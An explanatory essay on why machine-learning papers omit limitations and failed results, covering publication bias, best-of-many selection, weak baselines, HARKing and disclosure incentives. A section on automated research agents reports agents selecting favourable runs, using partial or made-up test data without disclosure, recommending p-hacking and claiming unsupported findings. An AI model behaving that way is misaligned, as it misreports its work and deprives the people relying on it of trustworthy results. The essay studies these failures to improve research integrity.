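# Candour about limitations in machine-learning papers

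## What a limitation is and how machine-learning papers are judged

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. A typical machine-learning paper proposes a method and gives test scores to show that it beats older ones. How far a reader can rely on those scores depends on the conditions under which they were obtained, and on what the researchers tried without success or never tried. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of machine-learning researchers, defines a limitation as a drawback in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. Candour about limitations means telling readers about the drawbacks one knows of.

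Failures and weaknesses can go unreported for different reasons. A team may never publish a failed experiment, may leave a known weakness out of a paper, or may not notice the weakness. People often treat these cases as the same, although they call for different remedies. Only leaving out a known weakness makes a paper less than candid. A team that overlooked a weakness needs better tests, and a team with a failed experiment needs a venue that will publish it.

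### How a paper is made and judged

To show that a new method for sorting photographs is good, a team compares it with an existing method, called the baseline. The team runs both methods on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring, so that different teams can compare their results. Often it also removes parts of its method one at a time to see which of them matter, which is called an ablation study. All of this involves choices about the data, the measure of success, and the learning program's many settings. Smith and colleagues list nine points in a project at which such choices can lead to limitations, from the make-up of the research team to the set-up of the ablations.

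Chance also affects scores. Training usually starts from random values, and the program often sees its examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines these random choices, and the same method can score differently with a different seed. Suppose the baseline scores 79, 81 and 83 per cent with three seeds, and the new method scores 80, 82 and 84. The new method's average is one point higher, but each method's scores span four points. A team that ran each method only once could have found the new one ahead by five points or behind by three. An early version of the REAL ML tool gives "only a single random seed was tried" as an example of something that narrows the claims a paper can support.

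Once researchers have their results, they write a paper. Many post it online straight away as a preprint, so readers can use it before any reviewer has checked it. They then submit it to a conference, since machine-learning conferences do much of the reviewing and publishing that journals do in other sciences. One of the largest is Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), whose *Main Track Handbook* (2026) describes the procedure in detail.

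The main text of a submission can be up to nine pages long, including figures and tables. References, technical appendices and a compulsory checklist do not count towards this limit. Reviewers are not told who wrote the paper, and the handbook tells them not to search for a preprint that would reveal the names. They do not have to read the supplementary material, so they judge the paper mostly on the nine pages, where describing a weakness leaves less room to describe a strength.

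Each reviewer grades the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, says whether the authors have dealt adequately with its limitations, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Scores of 3 and 4 are for papers that are technically solid but have drawbacks. For both scores, the handbook's example of a drawback is "limited evaluation", meaning too little testing.

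An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, reads the reviews and writes a first assessment for the authors. The assessment should name the issues that could decide the outcome, and the handbook gives as examples an incorrect proof that invalidates the main theorem and a missing critical baseline. It should also steer authors away from meeting unreasonable requests for more experiments. The authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and may report new results, but they cannot revise the paper at this stage. The reviewers and the area chair then confer without the authors, and the area chair decides with a more senior colleague. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors get one more page for the final version, and the reviews become public.

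NeurIPS and CVPR, a conference on computer vision, each reject about three-quarters of submissions. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 4,089 acceptances from 16,092 submissions. Authors can also submit to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* or a few other journals that review papers on a rolling schedule outside the conference cycle. Papers accepted by journals can also appear at conferences, and NeurIPS (2026) has announced that its December conference will feature 88 of them.

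### What counts as a limitation

Smith and colleagues developed their account of limitations while building a set of guided exercises for authors. They interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers and six people who knew the field but worked in areas such as social science or research ethics, then surveyed four more researchers who had tried the exercises on papers in progress.

The definition ties a limitation to what the authors claim. Using only English text is a serious limitation if a study's authors claim something about language in general, but hardly one if they claim something about English. Authors who find a limitation can therefore either run more experiments or claim less. The definition uses the word "may" because a limitation need not have made the result wrong, but it gives a reader reason to wonder whether it did.

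The tool's list of types is slightly wider than the definition. Some types fit the definition, such as poor generalisability (the results may not hold in other settings) and poor robustness (a small change in the assumptions upsets the results). But the list also includes heavy resource requirements, such as a need for specialised hardware, which are a drawback of the method but cast no doubt on the study's findings. Researchers call both things limitations, so readers have to work out each time which one they mean.

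A negative result, unlike a limitation, is a finding that a method did not work, or a hypothesis did not hold, as people had hoped or widely expected. Even a faultless study can produce one. If a team tests a popular training trick on twenty benchmarks, with many seeds each, and finds that it makes things worse, the result is negative but has fairly few limitations. Smith and colleagues nevertheless count negative results among the sources of limitations, giving the example of a theorem that researchers set out to prove but that turned out to be false. If their paper proves a weaker theorem instead, its claim is narrower.

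A null result is less conclusive. It means that a study found no clear difference between the conditions it compared, though one may still exist. In the photograph-sorting comparison with three seeds, the one-point gap is too small relative to the spread of the scores to mean much, but that does not show that the two methods are equally good. A hundred runs of each might well show that the gap is real.

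Smith and colleagues separate limitations from research ethics, which deals with harm to study participants, and from broader impacts, which are the consequences for society when others use the findings. A face-recognition system may work exactly as described and still serve a bad purpose, while a harmless system may have been evaluated with a badly designed test. These categories are not always kept separate in practice, since the NeurIPS review form has its own flag for ethical concerns but its question about limitations also covers negative effects on society.

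Authors often write plans for future work in place of limitations, so the two are easy to confuse. One participant in the REAL ML study spoke of "future work" limitations, meaning things the researchers did not test but somebody could explore later. Another, a specialist in learning theory, objected that a limitations section should not be a list of things the authors could have done or would like to do. The objection seems right, at least about wording. "We plan to extend the method to other languages" describes the authors' intentions. "We tested the method only on English" is a scope limitation, a statement that the study covered only certain models, data, languages or settings, and readers can use it to judge how widely the result applies.

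### Known knowns and known unknowns

Several participants sorted limitations by how much the authors know about them. A "known known" is a drawback whose effect the authors have seen. One researcher had tested several stopping criteria, the rules that decide when a procedure should halt, and chose one that made the method as efficient as possible but lowered its accuracy. The researcher knew how much accuracy was lost and could have reported the figure in the paper.

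A "known unknown" is something the authors know they have not tested, without knowing what they would have found. Another researcher evaluated a model on a music dataset that contained only Western music. The gap was obvious and limited what the paper could claim about music in general, but the experiment could not show how well the model would perform on other music.

The participants disagreed about whether papers should discuss gaps of this sort. One wanted authors to make every "I don't know" explicit, and to state the conditions under which they do know. Another, with a background in cognitive psychology, thought that speculative warnings could put people off useful work, and compared them to advice for pregnant women that lasted for decades before anyone tested it and found no risk. That worry is reasonable for predictions, such as "the model will fail on Indian music", but much weaker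 for plain descriptions of the test, such as "all our data were Western music", which involve no speculation. The REAL ML tool similarly advises authors to report what they know first and to label any speculation.

A third category, unknown unknowns, consists of possibilities that have not occurred to the researchers at all. Some participants used the phrase for anything untested, but Smith and colleagues reserve it for cases where the researchers cannot even speculate. Researchers cannot disclose these possibilities under any rule, so somebody else has to discover them by reviewing the paper or repeating the work under other conditions.

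### A normal part of research or a mark of bad research

The participants also disagreed on the more basic question of what a limitation is. Many held that all research has limitations, however rigorous it is. One of them described a limitation as anything that would put an asterisk on a conclusion, such as that model A is better than model B. The learning theorist saw limitations in the assumptions of every proof, since the result does not hold without them. Others saw limitations as signs of bad research. One called them "vulnerabilities" that expose a study to criticism, a sentiment that Smith and colleagues report was common. People who held this view were unenthusiastic about pointing out limitations, and over half of all participants feared that doing so would make rejection more likely.

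Smith and colleagues side with the view that limitations are inherent in research, and they use their tool to assure authors that there are always more to find. The opposing view has some merit, though. Some limitations come from constraints that no one on the team could have removed, such as a lack of computing power, and others come from poor practice, such as repeatedly running experiments on the same test data until the scores look good. Readers can find it impossible to tell the two apart. If a paper admits to using a single random seed, they can't tell from that alone whether the authors lacked the resources for a second run or did not bother, and a suspicious reviewer may assume they did not bother.

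The study cannot show how common either attitude is. The researchers recruited largely through social media and their own networks, and they note that their volunteers may have been more open to discussing limitations than most of the field. If so, the study probably understates the field's reluctance.

### An older ideal, and an invented example

In *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) asked scientists for "a kind of leaning over backwards". He wanted them to report everything that might make their experiment invalid, and to publish the result whichever way it came out. He thought avoiding false statements was not enough, and gave the example of an advertisement claiming that a certain cooking oil does not soak through food. The claim is true at some temperatures, but it is also true of every other oil.

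The same thing can happen in machine learning. Suppose a team builds a detector, a program that flags an AI system's answers when they deceive the user. It catches 95% of deceptive answers in short dialogues but 60% in long tasks, where the AI system works through many steps before it reports back. (Assume that it raises false alarms equally often in both settings, since a detector could catch every deceptive answer by flagging all answers.) Out of 1,000 deceptive answers in each setting, it would miss 50 in short dialogues and 400 in long tasks, eight times as many. The team is considering whether to publish only the 95% figure.

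Every word of such a paper could be true, and a reader would probably still assume either that the detector works about as well elsewhere or that nobody has checked. The authors know that both assumptions are false. If they had hoped that the detector would carry over to long tasks, the 60% is a negative result, and a paper without it omits a known limitation.

The problem would be different if the team had acted differently or known less. If the team had tested the detector only on long tasks and dropped the project in disappointment, the 60% would be an unpublished failure. If the team had never run the long tasks but had known about the gap, one sentence saying that the tests covered only short dialogues would have been candid enough. If nobody had thought that length might matter, the team would have had nothing to disclose, and the weakness would have gone unnoticed until somebody tried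 the detector on a long task.

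## How failed experiments drop out of the published record

One team dropped its deception detector after a disappointing result on long tasks. Outsiders would have learned of that result only if the team had finished the experiments, written them up and submitted the paper, and a conference or journal had accepted it. A disappointing result makes each of those steps less likely. The resulting difference between published findings and all findings is called publication bias.

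### Where failures disappear

Many failures disappear before there is a study to report. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue for publishing negative results in *Position*. They observe that researchers may quickly abandon a method that does not beat the best existing one on a standard benchmark, because they are unlikely to get it published. Abandoning it is easy, since a trial run may take only an afternoon and nobody outside the team knows it happened. Medical researchers enter many clinical trials in public registers before the trials start, which lets others count the trials whose results are never reported. Karl and colleagues note that pre-registration has not caught on in machine learning, so there is no comparable list of what teams set out to do.

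Researchers in other fields have measured how often finished studies are never written up. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), who found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of social-science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. The share could well be higher in machine learning, where experiments are easy to start and abandon, but a figure from social science cannot establish that.

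At the last two steps, authors decide whether to submit and reviewers decide whether to accept. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, argue that both groups hold back negative results and that it is hard to say how much each contributes. Authors may leave a failure unreported because they expect editors to prefer successes, and they may be right. Karl and colleagues admit that reviewers have rejected some of their papers for uncompetitive results. If authors anticipate rejection, a conference could accept every paper with negative results it receives and still publish very few. NeurIPS introduced a category for negative results in 2026, but it cannot help with results that researchers never write up.

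### How picking the best score inflates it

Failed experiments also go unreported in projects that succeed. A team may try ten variants of a method and report only the one with the highest score. Even if nobody is dishonest, that score will usually be too high.

Suppose all ten variants have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would get 80% right on an endless supply of test questions. On a limited set of questions, luck moves each score up or down. If these variations are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, a single variant scores above 81% about 16% of the time. The probability that all ten stay below 81% is 0.841 to the tenth power, or about 18%. So the best score is more than a point too high about 82% of the time.

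The same reasoning works for any level, and averaging over all levels gives the expected excess. This is the integral of 10·x·φ(x)·Φ(x)⁹ over all x, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score's luck is below x. It comes to about 1.54 points, so the team can expect to report about 81.5% for a method whose true score is 80%. A baseline of the same quality, run once, will look about a point and a half worse on average. With two variants the expected excess is 0.56 points, and with a hundred it is about 2.5.

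A point and a half is a large margin in machine learning, where new methods often win by less. Karl and colleagues cite Varoquaux and Cheplygina's (2022) study of machine-learning competitions, which found that in several cases the winners' margin was smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

The assumptions matter, though. Variants tested on the same questions tend to share some of their luck, which reduces the excess. Variants also usually differ in quality, so choosing the best score tends to pick a better variant. If the true accuracies also have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 2.2 points above the average variant, with half of that gap due to quality and half to luck.

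If the team tests its chosen variant on a new set of questions, the luck that got it chosen does not carry over, and its expected score is 80% again. If the luck came from the random seed, the team must also retrain the variant with new seeds, because otherwise it is still testing one lucky copy of the program. The team can instead report all ten runs. Their expected average is 80%, and readers can see that the 81.5% was the best of ten attempts.

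*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reproduces notes from the log of an AI agent that was training a language model to follow instructions. Before this training, the model had scored 0.473 on the full test of 541 prompts. The agent then got 0.52 on a sample of 50 prompts, but the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the score, was 0.07 for a sample that small, which is more than the apparent gain. The gain disappeared when the agent went back to all 541 prompts, and every later attempt at training made the model worse.

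However, programs can score lower on new data for reasons other than selection. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents' gains shrank by two-thirds on data from a later year than the one they had tuned on, but the data may also have changed between the years. Gencoglu and colleagues report that when other researchers made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs, the accuracy of existing programs dropped by 4 to 15%. Later work on a larger collection of images suggested that the new pictures were slightly harder, in which case the programs might have lost accuracy even if nobody had selected them by their test scores.

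### False successes across teams

Selection also happens across teams that don't know of each other. Suppose ten teams each test the same useless idea, using a procedure that wrongly declares a useless idea successful 5% of the time (its false-positive rate). The chance that all ten correctly find nothing is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false success is about 40%. This assumes that each team runs one test and that their errors are independent. The chance of a false success would be lower if the teams all used the same data, because they would tend to be wrong together, and higher if each team tried several versions.

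If only successes are published, a reader in the unlucky 40% of cases sees a paper or two supporting the idea and nothing against it. *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2018) describes almost the same situation with ten imaginary teams. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a false positive, and the tenth adjusts the method until it beats its rivals on the data at hand. Boulesteix and Eugster call the story a caricature and say that real examples are hard to give because the failures stay unpublished.

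A team that gets a positive result by chance will usually discover the mistake if it repeats the test on fresh data, since a useless idea passes a second independent test only 5% of the time. Reporting all its runs would warn readers if the team had run the failed experiments itself, but not if other teams ran them and left them unpublished.

### Weak baselines

A failed experiment can also appear in print as a success. A new method that loses to a well-chosen baseline may still beat a poor one, so a paper that uses only the poor one can report a positive result.

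Researchers can favour their own method without meaning to. Boulesteix and Eugster point out that a team will search stubbornly for a programming error when its own method scores badly, but tends to accept a bad score for a competitor's. The team may also choose poor settings for a method it does not know well, or leave the best competitors out of the comparison, while it keeps adjusting its own method to its data sets. Boulesteix and Eugster note that in research on classifying samples by gene activity, hundreds of authors had claimed over twelve years that their new method was better than the existing ones. They took this as a sign that something was wrong with the comparisons.

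The most detailed count comes from physics. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid change over space and time. Numerical programs can solve them approximately, but slowly, so many teams have tried to solve them faster with machine learning. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. In 76 of the 82 articles they found (93%), researchers claimed to do better than the standard method. In four they reported doing worse, and in two the results were similar or mixed.

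McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 winning comparisons were fair, using two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard program can run faster but less accurately on a coarser grid, so comparing a fast, rough machine-learning program with a slow, precise standard one credits machine learning with a speedup that the standard program could also have achieved. The second rule is to compare against a standard method that is efficient for the equation being solved. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. The grades depend on McGreivy and Hakim's judgement, but they passed an article whenever they were unsure.

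McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the results with stronger baselines, since an unfair comparison does not prove that the new method is slower. The standard method outperformed the new one in seven. The most-cited article in the review had reported a program up to a thousand times faster than the standard one, but it was only seven times faster than a better baseline. The second most-cited had reported a program 24 times faster, but it was ten times slower than a stronger baseline. McGreivy and Hakim chose mostly well-known articles on simpler equations, so the proportion of seven in ten cannot be extended to the whole literature.

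McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that authors leave out unfavourable comparisons. They took a random sample of 60 articles that used physics-informed neural networks, a popular approach that experts know to be much slower than standard methods for this kind of problem. Of the 76 articles that claimed their method was faster or needed less computation, 80% said so in the abstract. Only 8% of the 60 mentioned in the abstract how their speed compared, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim argue that these authors must have believed their methods were slower, which would make this a known limitation missing from published papers. Some may have been interested in something other than speed, which could explain why their abstracts omit the comparison, but a reader who wants to use the method would still expect to find it somewhere in the article.

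McGreivy and Hakim say plainly that they have evidence, not proof, that negative results go unreported, and that they covered only fluid-related equations. Lee cites their study as support for publishing failures, but omits these caveats and says the pair concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does not win.

### Hypotheses written after the results

A team can also hide its failures by choosing its hypothesis after seeing the results. Suppose the deception detector is useless, and the team tests it on eight kinds of dialogue, each with a 5% chance of a false success. If the tests are independent, there is a 34% chance that the detector will seem to work on at least one kind. If that kind is financial advice, the team can write a paper that first argues that lies about money have a distinctive pattern, then reports only the test that seems to confirm it. Readers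 will think the risk of a false success was 5%.

Hypothesising after the results are known is called HARKing. Gencoglu and colleagues think it is common in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. They describe "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard procedure for training such networks. Graduate students change a model's design by trial and error until the score improves enough to publish, and then somebody comes up with an explanation. Gencoglu and colleagues offer this as insiders' opinion and do not count how often it happens.

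Exploring the data first and thinking of an explanation later is a normal way to find ideas. But a paper that presents the idea as though it had come first conceals the number of attempts. The detector team could avoid this with two sentences, one saying that it tried eight kinds of dialogue and another reporting how the detector did on new dialogues about money.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

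Some journals offer Registered Reports, for which researchers submit their question and methods before they run the study. Reviewers judge this plan, and a journal that accepts it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), whom Lee also cites, found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports. A gap that wide is not due to chance, but nobody assigned the studies to the formats at random, so Lee goes too far in calling the comparison a controlled test. Researchers may choose a Registered Report to test a hypothesis they doubt or to repeat an earlier study they suspect was wrong, and such studies would produce fewer positive results in any format. The registered plans may also have led to stricter methods, which would reduce false positives without any change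 in what gets published.

The 96% rate of positive results is hard to believe even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in those papers were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, about 80% of the results would be positive. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right nearly every time and run studies that almost never miss a true effect.

McGreivy and Hakim recommend Registered Reports for machine learning. Gencoglu and colleagues propose much the same procedure but doubt there are enough good reviewers to use it everywhere. Karl and colleagues suggest a quicker procedure, in which authors who have already run their experiments first submit a version of the paper without the results. Reviewers judge the idea and the experimental set-up, then see the full paper and check that it is sound.

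Hiding the results from reviewers can prevent a rejection, but it does not help if the authors never wrote up the failure. A commitment made before the experiment can prevent both problems. However, such a commitment is easier to fake in machine learning than in a field where a study takes months, because a team could run the experiment over a weekend and submit a "plan" only if it had worked.

### Whether automated research agents select favourable results

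AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can carry out long tasks on their own, now run experiments and write papers about them. They can try many more variants than a person can, which increases the amount by which the best result is expected to exceed the average. People also select among the agents' outputs. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, notes that humans chose which machine-written papers to show in earlier demonstrations, but he reports every run of his own system.

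Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose between their own experiments. Good practice is to divide data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set used only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system groups of five experiments in which one experiment scored best on all three sets. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score.

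A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment. Agent Laboratory chose it in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 31.5%, down from 82%. In almost half its trials, The AI Scientist v2 now picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results, which it had never done before. Both systems' selection procedures had access to the test scores, so the design is partly to blame, and developers could fix that part by hiding the scores until the end.

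Luo and colleagues also found that both systems took shortcuts without disclosing them. In two of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory tested on only part of the data or on data it had made up. The AI Scientist v2 did similar things in at least five of 20 runs, and in four of these it reported accuracies of 97% or more on tests where deliberately wrong labels should have limited it to 70% or 80%. But when two measures of success disagreed, neither system seemed to pick the more favourable one on purpose.

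These systems ran on models that are now well out of date, but newer agents do some of the same things. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) summarise a case study by Owen (2026) in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they recognised the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, as would be expected if the runs were equally good and their scores differed only by chance.

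Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written submissions back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real results that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. These reporting errors may reflect carelessness as much as selective reporting, because a number from the wrong run doesn't necessarily make the results look better.

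Agents also misread results while they work, before they report anything. In the experiments in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), one task was to speed up the training of a small language model, and only 16% of the results that agents took for improvements had actually beaten the best so far. On another task, designing computer hardware, the figure was 29%. On the first task, later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements and on 20% of the results that agents had read as failures.

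In statistical analysis, much depends on the instructions. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which no effects existed and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas an analysis fixed in advance would have produced one 5% of the time. By the formula for the ten teams, picking the best of 15 independent tests would give a rate of about 54%, and picking the best of 76 would give about 98%. The request invited a search, so these rates do not show how the agents would respond to a neutral question.

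*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff compare versions of a product. Some staff wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. For example, it suggested removing the readings from unfavourable days.

Other agents resisted. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. One agent left its estimates almost unchanged but still claimed support in its conclusions. The other reported fewer significant results in the hoped-for direction, 5.0% instead of 15.8%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. They began with more marketable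 claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of the 11 people who gave a prediction had expected the agent to p-hack or pick out favourable results. Two projects are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers had also told the lead agent to double-check its assistants' work, and those checks caught five misreported results.

Agents sometimes select favourable results, but how often depends on the model, the surrounding software and the request. They can also leave a complete record of what they tried, which gives them an advantage over human researchers. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find faults, some of them planted, in machine-written papers. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. It was right 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound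 projects.

An agent can also repeat its work from the start without remembering the first attempt, which a person can't do. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random portions of the data and compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it chooses it overall. They use the ratio to correct the reported significance. In one application, an agent chose its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant, even though it tried to restrain its own search. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

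### Which failures deserve publication

Boulesteix and Eugster want more negative results in print, but they think publishing every failure would be both impossible and uninteresting. They say that most researchers, themselves included, have more ideas that disappoint than ideas that work. Reviewers would have to decide which failed ideas had been promising and which were bad ideas that nobody else would have tried.

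They recommend neutral comparison studies as a compromise. In such a study, researchers with no stake in any of the methods compare several of them, on data and measures chosen for stated reasons. A disappointing method then becomes one row in a useful table and does not need its own paper. But a neutral team can only include methods that are available, so these studies cannot recover ideas that their inventors dropped after a week. Boulesteix and Eugster add that many comparisons use only 10 to 15 data sets, which is probably too few.

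Another objection to publishing failures is that they could put others off a good idea. Gencoglu and colleagues mention that a negative result may come from a poor implementation, in which case the idea might still work if implemented well.

Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same problem, since a small improvement may come from a lucky setting or a favourable choice of data. In both cases, they argue, reviewers should look at how well the experiment was run. They are right, but the two risks are not equal. A single programming error is often enough to make a good method fail, but is less likely to make a bad method look good. Inventors who report that their own method failed have probably tried hard to find a bug and save it. Readers have more reason to ask for the code when a team reports that somebody else's method failed.

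Karl and colleagues suggest to reviewers that a failed new method deserves publication if the failure is surprising and the paper analyses why it happened, or at least says how others could find out. They also want usable code, particularly for surprising failures. They define a negative result broadly, however, as any experiment that does not show the new method to be significantly better, which includes null results from studies too small to show anything.

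Lee divides failed studies into those with flawed methods, those with sound methods that found no effect, and those where nobody can tell which of these happened. Lee considers sound studies almost always worth publishing, and flawed ones only if the error is common enough for a warning to be useful.

Lee's main argument is that leaving failures unpublished made sense when finding a report of someone else's failed attempt took longer than repeating the attempt. Language models can search very large numbers of reports, so a record of failures would now be usable. Lee adds that models trained mostly on success stories may overestimate how often experiments succeed, and that reports of failures could correct this. The closest evidence Lee cites is from chemistry, where a language model predicted reactions better after training on failed reactions as well as successful ones.

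Lee acknowledges that the argument is untested. The paper proposes an experiment in which language models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 clinical trials with and without access to related failures, but does not report running it. Reports would also still take effort to write and check, even if searching them is easy. Lee accepts that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of them, and that nobody will contribute good ones unless employers give credit for them.

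Some failures can be reported in a few lines. Karl and colleagues want conferences to encourage researchers with successful papers to say what did not work, if only in an appendix, and to ask competition winners to describe their earlier attempts. They would not give such papers higher scores, since that might tempt researchers to invent "fake failures". Some AI safety teams already publish their failed attempts. The team with ten equally good variants could list the other nine scores, which would be enough to show readers that the 81.5% was probably luck.

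## Why authors leave out limits they know about

In their interviews for REAL ML, Smith and colleagues asked researchers how they decide what to tell readers about the weaknesses of a method that works. Some admitted that they had left out limitations they knew about.

A hundred researchers answered the team's call for participants on social media. The team kept those who had both written and reviewed a peer-reviewed machine-learning paper, grouped them by experience and location, and drew 20 at random from the groups. Each sent in one of their own public papers, which the interviewer read beforehand so they could discuss real choices. The study had 30 participants in all, including other interviewees and survey respondents, and 22 of them were based in the United States. All of them volunteered, and the study is from 2022, so it is better evidence of what reasons researchers have than of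 how common each reason is today.

### What researchers told their interviewers

Over half of the participants said they feared rejection, and this had led some of them to disclose fewer limitations. A robotics researcher said that reviewers can reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. This researcher disclosed only a few, even when they knew of others, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another participant included three or four per paper, partly for practical reasons and partly to avoid admitting too much to reviewers. Readers of such papers cannot tell whether the authors knew of other limitations.

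Researchers in other fields have described the same fear. According to a 2012 article on biomedicine quoted by Smith and colleagues, researchers perceive a "transparency threshold", beyond which the chance of acceptance falls, perhaps to zero. Smith and colleagues also quote a 2013 article on management research that attributes the fear to low acceptance rates and the weight that universities give to publications. None of this shows that reviewers punish candour, but authors act on what they expect reviewers to do.

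Some omissions had more to do with custom. One participant knew of limitations that could harm society but left them out because other machine-learning papers did not mention such limitations. This kind of custom can persist because each paper that follows it gives later authors another example.

Several participants admitted playing down or omitting limitations because reviewers value general results. One said that researchers want to overemphasise how general their work is "even if it isn't necessarily true". Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of highly cited papers from two major conferences, in which generality was the third most common value that authors expressed. This pressure affects scope limitations most, because a team that writes "we tested the method only on English" gives up part of the general claim it thinks reviewers want.

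Page limits forced participants to choose which limitations to include, and several did not know how. The researcher who had tested a model only on Western music could have written two more pages about what the dataset left out and how that might affect society, but thought this would waste a machine-learning audience's time. A specialist in human-computer interaction reported that machine-learning researchers kept asking for a "Richter scale" to rank limitations by severity. Another participant proposed starting with the limitations known to have the most severe effects. Smith and colleagues adopted much the same advice but let authors judge severity themselves, so an author can still leave out an embarrassing limitation by calling it minor.

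Two early-career researchers said their advisers had told them they were admitting too many limitations. The advisers may have been right, since some junior researchers said they tended to overemphasise limitations because they lacked confidence, and a long list of trivial limitations can make an important one easy to miss. But a student may take advice to cut trivial limitations as advice to cut damaging ones.

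### The argument that silence should not pay

If the robotics researcher is right that reviewers use admissions against a paper, keeping quiet is the safer choice. But two economists showed in 1981 that under certain conditions an author gains nothing by keeping quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may leave the box unlabelled, but any label must be true. Buyers who see no label can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

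The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose that every team has tested its method under difficult conditions, and that the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). Readers know that all teams have run the test. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If no team reports its result, readers assume the average, 0.5, for all of them.
2. Teams with results above 0.5 do better by reporting. Once they do, the teams that are still silent have results between 0 and 0.5, and readers assume 0.25 for them.
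3. Teams with results between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by reporting too, and readers lower their estimate for the rest to 0.125.
4. The estimate halves at each further step until only a team with a result of 0 has nothing to gain by reporting.

Economists call this unravelling. Authors can work out in advance where the reasoning ends and report straight away, so the steps do not have to happen one after another. Readers then learn every result and treat silence as the worst possible news.

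In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may hide any of them but may not misstate them. The buyer assumes that any withheld fact is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

In Grossman's apple market, a law that forces sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying. By the same reasoning, a conference that could stop authors from lying would not need to ask them to disclose limitations.

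However, this result requires that authors have the information, that readers know they have it, and that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Disclosure must also be truthful and cost nothing to make or check. Machine-learning papers meet some of these conditions better than others. Readers who have the data can check a statement such as "we trained on 10,000 English sentences", just as a buyer can count apples. "Our method generalises well" is more like the claim of the doctor in Grossman's example to be the best in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no clear meaning.

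The interviews are hard to reconcile with full unravelling. If reviewers assumed the worst about everything a paper left out, admitting only three or four limitations could not protect it. The participants who did this evidently expected reviewers to overlook the rest. The robotics researcher said that reviewers also reject papers for admitting too little, which suggests that a few reviewers do notice omissions.

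### When readers cannot tell whether a test was run

When a paper gives no result for difficult conditions, its authors may never have run the test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies the corresponding case in business, where managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Kevin Smith, explains Dye's answer. Managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news.

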